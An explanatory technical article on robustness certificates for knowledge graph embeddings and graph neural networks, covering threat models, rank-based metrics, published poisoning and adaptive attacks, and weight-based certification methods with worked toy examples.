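# Robustness certificates and provable guarantees for knowledge graph embeddings and graph neural networks

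## Graph models, attackers and what a certificate states

A robustness certificate for a graph model proves that a given prediction stays the same under every change to the graph that a specified attacker could make. The graph can be a social network, a collection of papers that cite one another, a molecule or a store of facts. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a model that detects fake news on a social network, where people who spread fake news have a strong reason to add or delete connections to avoid detection. A certificate rules out such manipulation up to a stated number of added or deleted connections. The field is young, and *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) names only one earlier work that certified graph neural networks.

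### Knowledge graphs and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples (h, r, t): a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Six triples about films make a small one:

- (Tim Burton, directed, Alice in Wonderland)
- (Tim Burton, directed, Big Fish)
- (Johnny Depp, acted in, Alice in Wonderland)
- (Johnny Depp, acted in, Edward Scissorhands)
- (Helena Bonham Carter, acted in, Alice in Wonderland)
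- (Helena Bonham Carter, acted in, Big Fish)

Tim Burton also directed Edward Scissorhands, but the graph lacks that triple. Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps. For the query (Tim Burton, directed, ?), a model scores every entity as a possible tail and sorts them by score. Real knowledge graphs have many gaps. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* that most knowledge graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may be true or false.

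A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) is a model that gives each entity and each relation a vector and computes from three of these vectors how plausible a triple is. In TransE, the model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013, the relation vector is a step that should lead from the head to the tail:

$$s(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

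The norm is either the sum of absolute differences or the ordinary straight-line distance, and a score closer to zero means a more plausible triple. Some invented two-dimensional vectors show the arithmetic. (Bordes and colleagues rescale every entity vector to length 1, which this toy version skips.)

| Entity or relation | Vector |
|---|---|
| Tim Burton | (0, 0) |
| Johnny Depp | (0, 0.4) |
| Helena Bonham Carter | (0, −0.9) |
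| Alice in Wonderland | (1, 0.2) |
| Big Fish | (1, −0.3) |
| Edward Scissorhands | (1, 0.5) |
| directed | (1, 0) |

Adding the vector for "directed" to the vector for Tim Burton gives (1, 0). Alice in Wonderland is 0.2 away from this point, Big Fish 0.3 and Edward Scissorhands 0.5. The three people are all at least 1 away, so the films correctly rank above them.

Training moves the vectors until the triples in the graph score higher than false ones. The graph contains no false triples, so Bordes and colleagues manufacture them: they take a training triple and replace its head or its tail with a random entity. Each pair of a true triple and a corrupted triple (h′, r, t′) then contributes

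$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma + d(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r},\mathbf{t}) - d(\mathbf{h}'+\mathbf{r},\mathbf{t}')\big)$$

to the loss, where d is the distance and γ a fixed margin. A pair costs nothing once the true triple is closer by at least γ.

DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies where TransE adds. It starts from the bilinear score $\mathbf{h}^\top M_r \mathbf{t}$, in which each relation has its own matrix, and allows that matrix non-zero entries only on its diagonal. What is left is a weighted product, coordinate by coordinate:

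$$s(h,r,t) = \sum_i h_i\, r_i\, t_i$$

Swapping h and t leaves this sum unchanged, so DistMult gives "Tim Burton directed Big Fish" and "Big Fish directed Tim Burton" the same score. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls the implied symmetry of all relations clearly unrealistic. DistMult still performs well on FB15k, an extract of the Freebase knowledge graph with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. Yang and colleagues found the correct entity among its first ten answers 57.7% of the time, against 53.9% for their own version of TransE. Both models have scoring functions that fit on one line, which matters later for proving properties of them.

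### Ranks, and what counts as a good one

To test a model, researchers withhold some true triples and check how high it ranks them. In the toy graph, the withheld triple is (Tim Burton, directed, Edward Scissorhands), and TransE ranks Edward Scissorhands third, behind Alice in Wonderland and Big Fish, which Burton also directed. Bordes and colleagues proposed filtered ranking so that a model isn't penalized for ranking other correct answers higher. Before computing the rank, the evaluator removes every other candidate whose triple already appears in the training, validation or test data. Removing the two other Burton films moves Edward Scissorhands up to rank 1. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) also uses Burton's films to explain the rule. On FB15k, filtering raised the share of test entities that TransE placed in the top ten from 34.9% to 47.1%.

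The evaluation also includes the head query (?, directed, Edward Scissorhands), which the toy vectors get wrong. Johnny Depp's vector plus the "directed" vector lands 0.1 from the film's vector, while Tim Burton's lands 0.5 away. Filtering doesn't remove Depp, because the graph contains no triple in which he directed the film, so Burton ranks second.

Two numbers summarise such ranks over a test set T. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one over the rank, and Hits@k is the share of ranks that are k or better. *On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) writes the first as

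$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{2|T|}\sum_{(h,r,t)\in T}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_h} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_t}\right)$$

For the single test triple above, MRR is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75, Hits@1 is 50% and Hits@3 is 100%. MRR changes a lot when a rank near the top of the list shifts and very little when one far down does, while Hits@k changes only when a rank crosses the threshold k.

Ranking also needs a rule for ties. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation* (2020) separates an optimistic rank, which places the true entity first among candidates of equal score, from a pessimistic rank, which places it last, and defines the "realistic" rank as the mean of the two. A model that gave every entity the same score would earn a perfect optimistic rank on every query, so the pessimistic rank is the safe choice for a worst-case proof. The size of the candidate list matters too. Hoyt and colleagues note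 that evaluation on the WikiKG2 benchmark ranks the true entity among 1,001 candidates out of roughly 80 million, so a "top ten" guarantee there would be much weaker than it sounds.

### Message passing and the tasks that researchers certify

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's representation by repeatedly combining those of its neighbours. Each node starts with a vector of features, for instance which words occur in a paper. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the type of GNN that many certificates cover, one layer computes for node v

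$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\,\mathbf{h}_u^{(l)} W_l + \mathbf{b}_l\Big)$$

N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, W and b are trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every neighbour sends its current vector as a message, the node adds the messages with weights that depend on the degrees, and the trained part of the layer transforms the sum. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) gives the same layer in matrix form.

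After two layers, a node's output depends only on features at most two steps away, so changing the features of a node five steps away has no effect on it. Changing edges is more powerful. A new edge brings in a new neighbor's features and, by raising the degree d at both ends, reduces the weight of existing messages.

In node classification, the model assigns a class to each node. Chen and colleagues give the example of a GCN that flags predatory conferences in a publication database, where an author picks a publication date that makes the model misjudge a paper. All the nodes belong to one graph, so one change can affect many predictions. In graph classification, the model combines the node representations and assigns one class to the whole graph, such as a molecule. Bojchevski and colleagues presented their 2020 method as the first to provide certificates for this task.

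A classification certificate only has to cover the predicted class. Link prediction outputs a ranking, so its certificate must specify which property of the ranking is guaranteed. It could be that the first answer stays first, that a given entity stays within the top k, or that one triple keeps outscoring another. A proof of one of these guarantees need not prove the others.

### The threat model

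A threat model fixes what the attacker may change, when, how much, and what the attacker knows.

An attacker may change node features, add or delete edges, or alter the labels a classifier learns from. For knowledge graphs, *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a 2025 survey by Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, describes attackers who add, delete or modify triples and who introduce fictitious entities. An attacker can also control whole nodes. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) assumes one who takes over up to ρ nodes and rewrites all their features at will, which fits a hijacked account better than a limit on single features does.

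Attacks differ in when they occur. A test-time attack alters the input of a model whose weights are already fixed, while poisoning alters the data before training and so changes the learned weights.

*How much.* Work on images typically lets the attacker shift the whole input by a small distance. Edges and binary features have no small shifts, so *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) counts changes instead. Its global budget Q caps the changes in the whole graph, and a per-node budget q can cap the changes at any one node. For a feature matrix X with one row per node, the set of allowed matrices is

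$$\Big\{X' :\ \sum_j |X'_{ij}-X_{ij}| \le q \ \text{ for every node } i,\quad \sum_{i,j} |X'_{ij}-X_{ij}| \le Q\Big\}$$

Dropping the per-node cap makes the attacker stronger, since the whole budget can go to a single node. Two certificates against ten changes may therefore cover very different attackers if only one has the cap. Bojchevski and colleagues drop the cap and split the global budget into at most $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions. The split is useful because in many applications adding an edge is far more feasible than removing one.

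Even a small budget allows an attacker to produce an enormous number of graphs. Cora-ML, a citation graph used to evaluate many of these methods, has 2,995 nodes and thus about 4.5 million pairs of nodes. An attacker who makes exactly two changes, each adding or removing an edge between a different pair, can produce about ten trillion graphs.

Threat models also differ in whether the attacker gets a fresh budget for each target. In the single-node setting, each node faces its own worst graph. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) instead has the attacker produce one altered graph to flip as many predictions as possible, and can also limit the attacker to a certain number of nodes of its choice. Suppose an attacker can flip the prediction for any one of three nodes by spending the entire budget on it. The single-node count of robust nodes is then zero. But if no single graph within the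 budget flips more than one of the predictions, the collective guarantee is that two of the three survive. The collective figure is never lower than the single-node figure, and it is the right one when the attacker has only one graph to tamper with.

The results of an attack experiment depend heavily on what the attacker knows, such as whether they see the model's weights or only its answers. This makes little difference for a certificate, because the proof covers every change in the allowed set, including the one that an attacker with full knowledge would pick. The term "gray-box" in the subtitle of *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* can therefore mislead, since it refers to how much of the model's internal structure the proof uses and doesn't limit what the attacker knows.

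### Why test time and training blur for embeddings

A GNN takes the graph as input each time it makes a prediction, so changing an edge can change its answer even when its weights are fixed. A KGE such as TransE or DistMult uses the graph only during training. At test time, it answers queries using the vectors it learned from that graph.

Suppose an attacker deletes (Tim Burton, directed, Big Fish) from the toy graph after training. The vectors and the distances between them stay the same, so the model's answers do too. If the operator retrains, the training loss no longer includes a term for that triple. The vectors for Tim Burton, Big Fish and "directed" then move, and the vectors of other entities that share triples with them can move too. An attack on the graph of a KGE is therefore a poisoning attack, even if the attacker cares about a single query. A certificate against it has to cover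 what training would have produced, which is much harder to reason about than one pass through a fixed network. Without retraining, an attacker can still change the stored vectors.

The evaluation protocol can also change a filtered rank when no score has changed. If the evaluator builds the filter from the altered graph, deleting (Tim Burton, directed, Alice in Wonderland) puts Alice in Wonderland back among the competitors, and Edward Scissorhands drops from rank 1 to rank 2. A certificate about a filtered rank therefore needs a fixed list of triples for the filter.

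### The formal definition

Let G be the graph as observed, B(G) the set of all graphs that the threat model allows the attacker to produce from it, and $f_v(G)$ the model's prediction for node v. The prediction has a certificate if someone has proved that

$$f_v(G') = f_v(G) \quad \text{for all } G' \in B(G)$$

For poisoning, the statement covers the training procedure A, which takes a data set D and returns a model, and a query x:

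$$A(D')(x) = A(D)(x) \quad \text{for all } D' \in B(D)$$

Classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest, so the proof usually goes through a margin. Write y\* for the class predicted on the clean graph and $s_y(G')$ for the score of class y on the altered graph. The worst-case margin is

$$m(v) = \min_{G' \in B(G)}\ \min_{y \neq y^*}\ \big(s_{y^*}(G') - s_y(G')\big)$$

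If m(v) is positive, no allowed change alters the prediction. Computing m(v) exactly would mean searching all of B(G), which Chen and colleagues call intractable, but a provable lower bound on m(v) is enough if it is positive. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes the same idea with the sign reversed, using an upper bound on the lead that a wrong class could gain. The node is safe if that bound is zero or less.

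### How good a certificate is

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which it has a certificate. When additions and deletions have separate budgets, there is no single radius, and the result is instead the set of pairs $(r_a, r_d)$ for which the prediction has a certificate. A certificate with radius zero is valid but vacuous, because it only guarantees that the prediction stays the same when the input is unchanged.

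Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test cases that the model predicts correctly and that also have a certificate. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unmodified data. Some papers instead report a certified ratio, which counts certified predictions whether or not they are correct, so it can be high even for an inaccurate model. For example, a classifier that gives every node the same class has a certified ratio of 100% at every budget, but its certified accuracy is only the frequency of that class.

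Chen and colleagues call a certification procedure sound if every prediction it marks as robust is robust, and complete if it marks every robust prediction. Only the output of a sound procedure counts as a certificate. Most sound procedures are incomplete, meaning they fail to certify some nodes that no attack can flip, so a missing certificate doesn't show that an attack would succeed. If a sound method certifies 60 of 100 nodes and an attack succeeds against 25, then between 60 and 75 nodes are robust, and the status of the remaining 15 is unknown.

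Tightness describes how close a bound is to the true worst case, but its meaning depends on what information the method uses. Bojchevski and colleagues call their bound tight because it is the best possible bound given only how often the base model gives each answer under random noise. Some possible classifier with the same frequencies does as badly as the bound allows. The actual GNN may be much more robust, but the bound would not show it.

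Proofs also differ in how certain they are. The bounds of Chen and colleagues always hold, because they are calculated from the weights and the threat model. Methods that add random noise have to estimate from samples how often the model gives each answer. Bojchevski and colleagues draw a million samples for their graph experiments and state certificates that hold with 99% confidence. The remaining 1% is the risk that unlucky sampling made the estimate too high, not the share of allowed attacks that succeed. If each of Cora-ML's 2,995 nodes carried its own 1% risk, up to 30 of the estimates could be too high on average, unless the confidence level takes the number of nodes into account. These certificates also apply to the smoothed model, which outputs the most frequent answer under noise, so a user who deploys the original network gets no guarantee from them.

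A certificate does not show that a prediction is true. In the toy graph, TransE wrongly ranks Johnny Depp first as the director of Edward Scissorhands. A certificate for that answer might well exist, and it would prove that an attacker with the stated budget could not change it. Under the open-world assumption, the graph is often not enough to determine whether an answer is true, because a missing triple could be false or merely unrecorded. Coverage, meaning how often a set of answers contains the true one, needs a different kind of guarantee. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that certificates are also useful because the observed graph may already be corrupted. If the clean graph lies within the certified budget of the observed one, the model would have given the same answer on the clean graph.

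## What attack experiments show and why they prove no robustness

Researchers usually examine the robustness of a KGE by attacking it. They alter the training graph, retrain the model and measure how far the ranks of certain test triples fall. Since 2019, such experiments have shown that a few well-chosen edits can lower these ranks a lot. But these experiments can't show that a model withstands every edit an attacker could make, because no experiment tests more than a tiny share of those edits.

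### Attacks on chosen facts

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of this kind. It targeted 100 random test triples, on FB15k and on WN18, an extract of the WordNet lexical database. The models were TransE, its variant TransR, and RESCAL, which gives each relation a full matrix, whereas DistMult keeps only the diagonal. For each target, the attack finds the direction in which moving an entity's vector would lower the target's score fastest. It then ranks possible edits by how far each is expected to move the vector in that direction during training.

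Deleting one triple per target on WN18 cut TransE's MRR on the targets from 0.39 to 0.11 and RESCAL's from 0.41 to 0.02. Random deletions left them at 0.36 and 0.40. The attacks did less damage on FB15k, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its entities having more triples each. Four deletions per target cut TransE's MRR there from 0.26 to 0.19, and eight additions per target did no more damage to it than eight random ones. The smaller effects are hard to tell from noise, since random deletions raised TransE's Hits@10 on FB15k from 0.49 to 0.54.

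Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, asked which single triple, if added or removed, changes a target's score the most. Answering exactly means retraining once per candidate. Their method, CRIAGE, estimates the answer instead. It considers only triples that share the target's tail entity, and assumes that only this entity's vector moves noticeably. For DistMult the change in score is then

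$$\Delta s(h,r,t) \approx \sum_i h_i\, r_i\,(t'_i - t_i)$$

where t′ is the tail's vector after retraining. CRIAGE approximates t′ from the slope and curvature of the training loss around the old vector. On two tiny graphs, with 14 and 104 entities, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the estimates with actual retraining for ten random targets. The two orderings of the candidates had a rank correlation of at least 0.94.

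They then added one fake triple per target on larger graphs. Over all test triples, DistMult's Hits@1 fell from 37% to 26.9% on YAGO3-10, which has 123,170 entities, and from 93.1% to 77.9% on WN18. The drops they highlight, 50.7 and 27.3 points, are much larger because they cover only the 100 triples per graph that DistMult ranked first by the narrowest lead.

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) lowered a target's rank by raising a competitor's. Suppose the target is (Tim Burton, directed, Edward Scissorhands) and the attacker wants Johnny Depp to outrank the film. The attacker adds (Johnny Depp, directed, Tim Burton). DistMult gives a triple the same score when its two entities are swapped, so training also raises the score of (Tim Burton, directed, Johnny Depp). Filtered ranking would remove Depp if the attacker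 added that second triple directly, but it doesn't remove him when only the reversed triple is added.

This symmetry attack cut DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 on WN18RR, a version of WN18 without its inverse relations. The attack targeted test triples that the model had ranked in its top ten. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried inverse relations and chains of two relations, which mostly did less damage.

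| Attack | Model and graph | Edits per target | Clean MRR | After random edits | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, deletion | TransE, WN18 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, deletion | TransE, FB15k | 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Zhang and colleagues, addition | TransE, FB15k | 8 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues, addition | DistMult, YAGO3-10 | 1 | 0.458 | 0.442 | 0.372 |
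| Bhardwaj and colleagues, symmetry | DistMult, WN18RR | up to 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, symmetry | TransE, FB15k-237 | up to 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The rows use different targets, so they don't rank the attacks against each other.

### An attack on the whole graph

These attackers all targeted chosen facts and used the model's learned vectors. *When Confidence Turns Against You*, a 2026 paper by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues in the DICE group at Paderborn University, presents an attack that needs only the model's scores and aims to make link prediction worse overall. They sort the training triples by score and divide the list into ten equal bands. They then pick triples from one band, replace the head, relation or tail of each at random, and retrain the model. The attack may change 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples, so even the smallest limit allows about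 5,400 changes on FB15k-237. The study covers five graphs and eight models with six random seeds per setting, for a total of 9,792 experiments.

At the 6% budget, the attack reduced DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 by 12.4%, compared with 8.2% for random corruption, where the corrupted triples came from anywhere in the graph. The largest loss was 44.5%, for DualE on WN18RR, compared with 30.9% under random corruption. This comparison favors the attack because its reported loss is the worst of ten bands. Even if all bands were equally harmful, the worst of ten noisy averages would tend to exceed a single random baseline. Random corruption still did more damage in a few cases. For example, RotatE on the medical graph UMLS lost 10.1% under random corruption and 6.3% under the attack.

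The pattern across bands is better evidence that scores help an attacker. On the three denser graphs, the statistically significant differences cluster in the middle-to-upper bands. Lower bands are often the most damaging on the two sparse graphs, perhaps because a low-scoring triple there may be one of the few facts about its entities.

### What a success and a failure prove

Let R be the true radius of a prediction, meaning the largest number of edits that can never change it, whichever edits the attacker picks. If a certificate covers r edits and somebody has found k edits that do change the prediction, then

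$$r \le R \le k-1$$

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and certificates as giving a lower bound. A failed attack changes neither bound. For example, if a certificate covers one edit and an attack with six edits succeeds, R is between 1 and 5, and a failed attack with five edits does not narrow that range.

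Bhardwaj and colleagues' results for TransE on WN18RR show that a failed attack can be misleading. One version of the symmetry attack lowered the model's MRR on the targets from 0.36 to 0.24, but another version raised it to 0.57, and their attack with chains of two relations raised it to at least 0.53. They suspect that the added chains helped TransE with all triples, including the targets. Someone who had run only the chain attack might have called the model robust.

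A successful attack proves only that a prediction is vulnerable to the edits the attacker made. Zhang and colleagues put the edits for all their targets into the graph at once. One deletion per target on WN18 therefore meant up to 100 deletions in total, and the experiment doesn't show that the attack on any target would have succeeded with that target's deletion alone. The symmetry attack on DistMult added up to two triples for each of 1,315 targets, or up to 2,630 in total, about 3% of WN18RR's training data. Any of these predictions could still have a valid certificate for one or two edits.

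Training is also random, so retraining on an unchanged graph can change ranks. A change in rank can therefore be attributed to the edit only if the comparison controls for the random seed.

### The size of the search

FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. The number of triples one can write down with them is

$$14{,}541^2 \times 237 \approx 5 \times 10^{10}$$

Only 272,115 of these triples are in the training data, so an attacker has about 50 billion possible insertions and about 10²¹ possible pairs of insertions. If retraining took one minute, trying each insertion on its own would take about 95,000 years. The DICE attack's 2% budget allows far too many combinations to enumerate, since the number of ways to choose the triples has more than 11,000 digits even before the attacker decides what to replace.

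Attackers search only a small part of this space. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow only triples that involve one of the target's entities, which still leaves millions of candidate additions on FB15k-237, compared with at most thousands of candidate deletions. On YAGO3-10, CRIAGE has up to 4.5 million candidates per target. It uses gradient steps to look for the most harmful vector and a small network to translate that vector back into a head and a relation, rather than scoring every candidate. Zhang and colleagues score edits one at a time and take the best few, so they can miss two edits that are harmful only in combination.

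Each shortcut makes sense for an attacker, who needs only one set of edits that works. But it leaves other sets of edits untested, so a defender can't rule out that one of them would succeed.

### Defences that tailored attacks broke

Research on GNN defences shows the consequences of treating failed attacks as evidence of robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in their category, before running any experiments.

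| Defence | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the matrix of edges with a simpler, low-rank approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph together with the model's weights |
| GRAND | Trains the model to give consistent answers on randomly altered copies of the features |
| GNNGuard | Filters messages between nodes with dissimilar representations |
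| RGCN | Represents features as probability distributions and gives uncertain ones less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted mean of the neighbours' messages with a soft median |

Almost all the original papers relied on attacks that took no account of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead designed an adaptive attack for each defence, meaning one built with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. Jaccard-GCN, for example, removes edges between dissimilar nodes because existing attacks tend to add them. An attacker who knows this can avoid the filter by adding edges only between nodes that are similar enough to pass it.

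SVD-GCN was harder to attack. Standard attacks use up their budget on edges that the approximation removes, and the approximation also makes the gradients unstable, which misleads attacks that rely on them. Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for harmful edges using a substitute with more stable gradients, then tested those edges on the unmodified defence. Their first poisoned graphs for ProGNN worked only if the model was trained from the same random seed as in the attack. They fixed this by searching against several models with different seeds. In both cases, the first attacks failed for technical reasons that had little to do with robustness.

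The attacks targeted single nodes and the whole test set, both before and after training. In attacks on the whole test set, the attacker could change 2.5% of the edges before training or 5% after it. On Cora-ML, all seven defences were less robust than their papers had reported. Most offered little or no improvement over an undefended GCN, and some did worse. The accuracy of SVD-GCN fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

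Defences in computer vision had already failed in the same way. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks and another that broke seven of nine defences. *GPromptShield*, a 2026 paper on another graph defence, still identifies the same problem for graphs: most defences depend on some property that distinguishes genuine edges from malicious ones, and an attacker can choose malicious edges that have it too.

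*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger re-evaluation, with over 453,000 experiments, but it leaves out attacks fully tailored to a defence. GNNGuard looks strong in its results. When the attacker could make one change at test time on the citation graph Cora, the best attack flipped 32% of the targeted predictions of a plain GCN and only 8% of GNNGuard's. Ngo and colleagues did optimise one general-purpose attack directly against the defended models, and it made little difference. That is mildly encouraging for the defences, but the attack wasn't built around the weak points of each one.

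Ngo and colleagues mainly found that attack results depend heavily on the set-up. Many earlier papers overstated the strength of their attacks because their choice of target nodes left out most nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues also tested a crude baseline that chooses edges from node degrees and features, without gradients. It tied for the strongest test-time attack against GNNGuard on the citation graph CiteSeer. If such a simple method can match sophisticated attacks, those attacks probably fall some way short of the worst case.

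### What attacks are good for

Attacks are useful even though they cannot prove robustness. They can take little compute. Zhang and colleagues needed between 0.13 and 14 seconds per target on a laptop to choose the edits, not counting retraining. Attacks also work on almost any model. The DICE attack ran on eight KGE models with different scoring functions and needed no proof about any of them. Bhardwaj, the lead researcher on the symmetry attack, argues in her thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2022), that building robust models requires methods for finding how existing ones fail. Her simpler attacks matched or beat attacks that needed more compute.

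Attacks can expose faults specific enough to act on. The symmetry attack, for example, points to the symmetry of DistMult's scoring function. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE to look for errors in the data. They planted one false triple next to each of 100 known triples, then picked the neighbour with the least influence on the known triple. This found 42% or 55% of the false triples, depending on how they were generated, compared with about 20% for guessing. The test was easier than cleaning a real graph because the researchers knew that each neighbourhood contained exactly one error.

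*Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the DICE group, uses edits to find which triples a model depends on. Deleting triples that the model separated moderately well from false alternatives usually hurt performance most. Adding missing triples that the model already ranked highly often improved MRR, possibly because some of them were true. Individual figures from its 5,082 experiments need caution, because deleting more triples did not always cause a larger loss. On FB15k-237, the largest loss for the model Keci was 23.7% after deleting 6% of the triples, 12.3% after 8% and 60.9% after 10%.

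Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest reusing the altered graphs from successful attacks as a quick test for new GNN defences. A defence that fails on them is not robust, but one that passes must still be tested against attacks designed for it.

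## Proofs computed from a trained model's weights

With a trained model's weights in hand, it is often possible to calculate how much damage the worst allowed edit would do, without trying the edits one by one. Suppose a GNN classifies a node by averaging its neighbours' margin scores, where a positive score favours the predicted class over its rival. Four neighbours score +2, +1, +1 and +1, so the average is 1.25. The attacker may add neighbours, and the lowest score any node in the graph has is −4. One such neighbour lowers the average to

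$$\frac{2+1+1+1-4}{5} = 0.2$$

Any other new neighbour would leave a higher average, so the prediction has a certificate for one addition. Adding two neighbours with −4 brings the average to −3/6 = −0.5, which is a successful attack, so there is no certificate for two additions.

The worst edit is easy to find here because there is only one layer. In a real GNN, the scores pass through several layers, so most methods compute a lower bound on the margin, which must be tight enough to be useful. Suppose an analyst can prove only that no node scores below −6. The margin after one addition is then at least (5 − 6)/5 = −0.2, which is too low to certify the prediction, although the true worst case is 0.2. Proving a limit of −4.5 would raise the bound to 0.1, which is enough for a certificate.

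### Changed features

Zügner and Günnemann published the first method of this kind for GNNs in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their attacker flips binary features but does not change edges. With fixed edges, a GCN consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, of which only the ReLUs are hard to minimise.

The method first finds the lowest value R and the highest value S that the input z of each ReLU can take. In the first layer, this only requires sorting. For each feature, one computes how much flipping it would raise z, keeps the best q flips at each neighbour, and adds the Q largest of these to the clean value. If R is at least zero, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if S is at most zero, it outputs zero. Only a range that includes both signs needs an approximation. In that case, the method lets the output h be any number that satisfies

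$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le \frac{S\,(z-R)}{S-R}$$

With R = −1 and S = 3, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 in the actual network, but these constraints allow any output from 0 to 0.75. The attacker in the relaxed problem therefore has more freedom than the real one, so a margin that stays positive under the relaxed attack also stays positive under the real one.

Features can only be 0 or 1, which would still make the search hard. Zügner and Günnemann let them take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. They prove that this second relaxation doesn't change the optimal value, because the program always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1.

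Solving a linear program for every node would be slow, so the method uses the program's dual, a related problem in which every feasible solution gives a value no higher than the original's minimum. Any dual solution with a positive value therefore proves robustness, even if it is not the best one. A simple formula supplies a good dual solution, and computing the bounds with it takes about as much computation as running the GNN once per class. Compared with optimising the dual, the formula lowers the average certified radius only slightly, by 0.54 changes on Cora-ML, 0.18 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed, another citation graph.

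The dual solution also provides candidate features to flip. If flipping them changes the real network's prediction for a node, that node is provably vulnerable. For GCNs with one hidden layer and ordinary training, these proofs and attacks together left at most 30% of nodes undecided at any budget on the three graphs. With 12 changes allowed, 54% of Cora-ML's nodes had certificates and about a quarter were provably vulnerable. On CiteSeer, 17% had certificates and two thirds were provably vulnerable.

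Nodes surrounded by others of the same predicted class were certified against the most changes. For almost all the Cora-ML nodes certified against 50 or more changes, at least 80% of the nodes within two steps shared one class. This fits the opening example, where every positive neighbour adds to what the attacker has to overcome.

### Training a model to have certificates

The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can push it up. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual loss. For a node of class y it is

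$$\sum_{k \ne y} \max\big(0,\ M - \underline{m}(y,k)\big)$$

Here $\underline{m}(y,k)$ is the lower bound on the margin over rival k. The penalty is zero once every bound reaches M, so greater confidence does not reduce it further. For labelled nodes, M is about 2.2, which corresponds to a worst-case probability of 90% for the right class. For unlabelled nodes, M is only about 0.4, or 60%, because the model's current prediction is used as their class and may be wrong.

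| Graph | Nodes | Certified ratio at 12 changes, ordinary → robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes | Accuracy on labelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 17% → 76% | 67% → 68% | 100% → 99% |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 54% → 91% | 83% → 83% | 100% → 100% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 15% → 63% | 86% → 86% | 99% → 90% |

Accuracy on the unlabelled nodes, which is what matters in use, did not fall on any of the graphs. But on CiteSeer, raising the training budget from 12 changes to 48 lowered accuracy from 68% to 66% on unlabelled nodes and from 99% to 87% on labelled ones.

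The certified ratios include wrong predictions. The robust CiteSeer model classifies about 71% of all nodes correctly, yet 76% have certificates, so at least 5% of the nodes have a certified wrong answer. The threat model differs between the graphs. The attacker may change at most 1% of the features at any one node, which is 37 features on CiteSeer but 5 on PubMed. An attacker with 12 changes can make them all at one CiteSeer node but has to spread them over at least three PubMed nodes.

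### Changed edges in models based on PageRank

Bojchevski and Günnemann handled edges later in 2019, in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, by choosing a model in which edges play a simple role. A neural network first scores every node from that node's own features. Only then does the model use the graph, to average these scores. The weights of the average come from a random walker who starts at the target node v, follows a random edge with probability α at each step and otherwise jumps back to v. The share of time the walker spends at node u is u's personalized PageRank, $\pi_v(u)$. The margin of class y\* over class y is then

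$$m(v) = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{u,y^*} - H_{u,y}\big)$$

where H holds the scores from the neural network. This is the opening example with unequal weights. Changing an edge changes the walker's route and leaves H untouched.

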